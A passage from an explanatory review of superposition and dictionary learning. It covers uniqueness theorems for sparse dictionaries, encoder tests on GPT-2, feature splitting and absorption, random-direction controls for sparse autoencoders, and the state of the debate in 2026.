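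They then trained three kinds of encoder on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. A second language model wrote a description of each feature from the passages that activated it, and another copy of that second model used the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions had a median score of 0.83 for an encoder with one hidden layer and about 0.6 for the ordinary autoencoder.

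The thresholding circuit also scored about 0.6, although it was the only iterative method of the three. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning and say that the hidden-layer encoder's lead still needs an explanation. An encoder with a hidden layer can also compute new combinations of features, which may be easy to describe even if the language model never uses them. Earlier researchers kept the encoder simple because of this concern. The synthetic results are therefore much stronger evidence than the GPT-2 results that a single pass limits feature recovery.

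### When the learned dictionary has to be the right one

A better encoder can't help if several dictionaries fit the activity equally well. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) worked out conditions under which only one dictionary fits. Their initial motivation was the Berkeley work on nerve bundles.

They assume that each example has the form x = As, where the list s has at most K active variables, and that no two different lists with K or fewer active variables produce the same activity. The second assumption is the spark condition, which compressed sensing also uses. Suppose a learner, using any algorithm, finds another dictionary B, also with N columns, that reproduces every example exactly from lists with at most K active entries. If there are enough examples of the right kinds, B must equal A apart from the order and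 scale of its columns, and the lists must match apart from corresponding changes in order and scale.

With K = 1, N examples are enough, one for each variable. Each example lies along a single variable's direction, so any dictionary that represents it with one active entry must contain that direction. For larger K, each example combines several directions. If K = 2, the examples with variables 1 and 2 active fill a plane, and those with variables 1 and 3 active fill another. The two planes meet in a line, which gives the direction of variable 1. Most of Hillar and Sommer's proof shows that any other dictionary that fits the examples must produce the same planes and therefore the same intersections.

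A code that can be decoded with a known dictionary may still fail the spark condition and have too few dimensions for the dictionary to be learned from examples. For example, when two neurons encode three nonnegative variables, two of them active, L1 minimization recovers every list if it has the correct dictionary. But the activity can be anywhere in the plane, and any three directions that surround the origin can reproduce it exactly with at most two active entries, so the examples don't determine the dictionary.

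The theorem requires many examples for every possible set of K active variables, and the number of sets grows explosively. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended it to noisy data, where the error in the recovered dictionary is at most proportional to the noise. They also reduced the number of examples that suffice for any dictionary satisfying the spark condition:

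| Result | Sufficient number of examples | N = 16, K = 3 | N = 256, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, specially constructed lists | K·C² | 940,800 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Hillar and Sommer, random values for every active set | (K + 1)·C | 2,240 | 3.7 × 10^15 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, noise allowed | N·(K − 1)·C + N | 17,936 | 7.3 × 10^17 |

Here C is the number of ways to choose K variables out of N. The result for random values needs fewer examples because it holds for almost every dictionary, rather than for every dictionary that meets the spark condition.

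These numbers are sufficient but probably much larger than necessary. O'Neill and colleagues trained on only 1,024 examples with N = 16 and K = 3, and sparse coding still did fairly well. Garfinkle and Hillar leave open how many examples are needed, but they show that the data don't have to contain every possible set of active variables. It is enough, for instance, to arrange the variables in a circle and use only sets of K neighbours. The sets containing a given variable must have no other variable in common, because otherwise the flat spaces don't intersect in a single direction.

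### Which conditions are missing

The theorems assume that a layer's activity is a sparse sum of fixed directions, with only a small bounded error. Nobody knows whether trained networks meet these conditions. In one experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, an autoencoder accounted for 85% of the variance of a language model's activity. The remaining 15% could come from features the autoencoder missed, poor encoding, or activity that isn't a sparse sum.

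The amount of data required is another problem. That autoencoder had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time, and it trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). If the network had that many features, with that many active at a time, the (K + 1)·C rule would require about 10^496 examples. No collection of text could be that large, so any guarantee for language models would have to rely on restrictions on which features occur together. Garfinkle and Hillar show that the required number of examples is manageable if K stays fixed as N grows, or if the learned lists use relatively few sets of active entries.

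The researcher also has to choose the dictionary size N without knowing the number of true directions. The theorem for noisy data allows for a dictionary that is somewhat too large. If the data contain suitable sets of active variables, with each variable in exactly two of them, each extra column removes the guarantee for at most one true direction. With 100 true directions and 110 columns, at least 90 of the true ones would still appear. The size still needs some upper limit, because a dictionary with one column per example fits the data perfectly without revealing anything about the true directions.

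In principle, a researcher could confirm a result without knowing the true features. If a learned dictionary and its lists reproduce the data and satisfy the theorem's assumptions, no essentially different solution of the same size exists. But checking the spark condition is computationally intractable in general, and the theorem requires too much data to confirm results this way for anything as large as a language model.

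### A three-step framework

Klindt and colleagues combined such results into a framework for both brains and artificial networks, in a 2025 preprint and then in their 2026 article. They suppose that a list of sparse variables, s, generates the data through a complicated function, such as the one that turns "an elephant and a pink ball" into a picture. A network then converts the data into activity x through another complicated function. They have to explain why the two functions together should give x = As, how to recover s from x, and how to tell whether the recovery worked.

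The explanation for x = As comes from identifiability theory, which studies when a learner is guaranteed to recover the variables behind its data. Reizinger and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a network that classifies as well as possible represents the underlying variables up to a linear transformation. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and the two together. A vision model's activity for the combined picture resembled the sum of its activities for the separate ones. Across ten such examples, the resemblance was well above the baseline in the model's activity, but not in the pixels.

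To recover s, they rely on compressed sensing, sparse coding and the theorem of Hillar and Sommer. They judge the result by measures of interpretability such as the word intrusion task, in which a person sees several words that activate a feature strongly and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Murphy and colleagues found in 2012 that precision on a task of this type rose from 46% for an ordinary compressed representation of words to 92% for a sparse nonnegative one.

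The steps don't yet fit together because they rest on different assumptions. The identifiability theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables, so it doesn't cover superposition, where variables outnumber dimensions. It also typically assumes dense variables on a sphere, whereas compressed sensing needs sparse ones. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both gaps.

The interpretability step rests on the assumption that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. Even if that is correct, some interpretable directions may not be true features. Judgments of interpretability also depend on context. Among "apple", "orange" and "android", the odd one out is "android" if the subject is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

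### Features that split, merge and change

Recovering features is not easy. Dictionaries of different sizes do not reliably contain the same features, and neither do dictionaries from separate training runs on the same activity. A larger dictionary often divides a single feature from a smaller one into several, which researchers call feature splitting.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an early example from small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Dictionary learning found several features for each digit, one for each slightly different way of drawing it. These features were interpretable and had the right effects on the output, but they could equally have been clusters of similar images. The researchers found no number of features beyond which the error fell much more slowly. They had hoped to find one, because it would have suggested the true number of features.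 To get a low error, they needed either many active features per image or nearly as many features as images. A dictionary that large is close to the trivial one that the uniqueness theorems exclude.

The opposite failure, feature absorption, occurs when a specific feature takes over part of a general one. It follows from the objective itself. Suppose a network stores "animal" and "dog" in directions at right angles, and "dog" never occurs without "animal". When both have the value 1, the correct dictionary uses two latents of value 1, which add 2 to the sum of absolute values. A dictionary that replaces the "dog" direction with one halfway between the two can reproduce the same activity with a single latent of value √2, which adds about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the wrong dictionary, whose "animal" latent is zero whenever the animal is a dog. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by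 Chanin and colleagues on feature absorption.

The same example violates Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on active sets. Every set that contains "dog" also contains "animal", so no intersection of sets isolates the direction for "dog". One could add any multiple of the "animal" direction to it, adjust the coefficients of "animal" to compensate, and still reproduce every example exactly. Concepts that contain one another are common in language, so absorption isn't only an encoder defect that a better algorithm would remove.

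The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data with different starting weights learn different features. Klindt and colleagues suggest that imperfect methods might be the cause, since theory predicts a unique answer when its conditions hold. They also cite evidence that features from different networks converge on similar concepts. Given the amortisation gap, imperfect methods are a plausible part of the explanation, but if the conditions for uniqueness don't hold, even a perfect optimiser could learn different dictionaries.

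### Autoencoders that keep their random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could recover known features from synthetic activity. They mixed 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per example, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For one of these designs, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had an overlap above 0.8 with any latent. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each example and sets the rest to zero, recovered 99.9% of the features.

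This setting is demanding by the standards of compressed sensing, although Korznikov and colleagues call it the simplest. By Donoho and Tanner's formula, recovering 20 active variables out of 3,200 takes about 139 dimensions, and more than 110 even if the values are nonnegative. With 100 dimensions, L1 minimization would usually fail to recover the lists even if it had the true dictionary. TopK's success shows that the directions could still be learned, so the other designs' failure is evidence about those designs and doesn't show that the features were beyond recovery.

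In a second test, some features were thousands of times as frequent as others. All the autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. In this test, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, which helps explain how an autoencoder can reproduce so much of the activity while missing most of the features. If the 57% that TopK missed are the rarest, they account for less than 2% of activations and so matter little for reconstruction, though they may still be the features a researcher most wants to find.

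Real activity from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B has no known list of true features to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with restrictions on what they could learn. One version kept its decoder directions at their random starting values. A looser version let each decoder direction change but required an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A third fixed the encoder's directions and learned only the encoder's thresholds and the decoder.

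The looser version came close to the fully trained autoencoder. In one comparison on Gemma, it explained 79% of the variance, while the fully trained autoencoder explained 85%. In a test like O'Neill and colleagues', a language model used descriptions of latents to predict which passages would activate them. Its accuracy was 0.88 for the looser version's latents and 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder's. When the researchers edited latents to change one fact in a model's output while leaving others alone, the looser version did as well as or better than the fully trained autoencoder.

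However, an overlap of 0.8 leaves more room for learning than it seems to. A unit vector can have an overlap of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to the start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02. So a latent that "barely moved" could have turned a long way towards a real feature.

The version with fully fixed decoder directions is a cleaner control, and its results were more mixed. It explained only 58% of the variance, and its editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained version. But it matched the fully trained version, at 0.70, when a classifier used the single best latent to detect a concept such as a profession or a language. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

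These results count most against using concept detection as evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Reconstruction and editing do distinguish learned directions from completely random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### No uncompressed signal to check against

Isely and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their 2010 simulations because they had the uncompressed signals. They could use the matrix R to reconstruct signals from the sparse lists and compare them with the originals, and for synthetic patches they also knew the true patterns. A failure would have been obvious, because a weighted sum of 128 random measurements can account for only about half the variance of 256 independent pixels. That gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3 decibels, far below the 34 or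 more in their results on synthetic patches.

Even in 2010, only part of that check was possible for photographs. Isely and colleagues note that natural images have no true sparse dictionary, so they could measure how well the lists reproduced the pixels but not whether the patterns were correct. With a language model, researchers can't even make the comparison with uncompressed signals, because the text they have isn't a list of feature values. Reproducing the layer's activity x doesn't replace that comparison, since it corresponds to reproducing only the compressed signals on the fibres in the nerve-bundle model.

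The closest counterpart to R is the set of passages that most strongly activate a latent. Both describe what a unit responds to. But R makes a numerical prediction of the original signal, and that prediction can be wrong. A verbal description of a latent only predicts when the latent will be active, so it can be accurate even if the latent corresponds to nothing the network uses.

Researchers can intervene on a latent to see whether the network's output depends on it, a test that the 2010 simulations didn't include. The result is better evidence that the network uses the latent than a description of the latent is. It still doesn't identify one correct dictionary, because changing a latent that mixes two real features also changes the output.

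### How researchers judge the hypothesis in 2026

Researchers largely agree that superposition occurs in toy networks, where they can count the features, but they disagree about how much the evidence shows for large trained networks. In their 2026 article, Klindt and colleagues take superposition as an established observation and ask how to exploit it. Barez and colleagues list it among the field's "core hypotheses" and treat the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem.

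*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* rates individual claims about features on a six-level scale instead of giving one overall verdict. The levels range from claims that a feature is present in a layer's activity to claims that explain the network's computation. Training a classifier to detect a named property supports only a claim near the bottom of the scale. Supporting a claim near the top requires intervening on the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. The survey also finds that recovered features have been useful for detection and intervention in particular settings, though features can be useful in these ways without being the network's true variables.

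Part of the disagreement is about what superposition means. Klindt and colleagues define it as a linear representation in which some feature directions overlap, and they note that this can happen even when there are enough dimensions for all the features. If superposition instead means having more features than dimensions, showing it requires counting the features. Dictionary learning doesn't provide that count, because the researcher chooses the number of latents.

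In 2024, Anthropic distinguished a "strong superposition hypothesis" from the possibility that features are "just a pragmatically useful abstraction". The strong version implies a definite list of features to find. Splitting, absorption and dependence on the seed make such a list harder to establish, but they don't rule it out, since the same failures can occur on synthetic data that has a definite list of features. Better evidence would be an autoencoder that clearly outperforms autoencoders with random directions and finds the same features from different starting weights.
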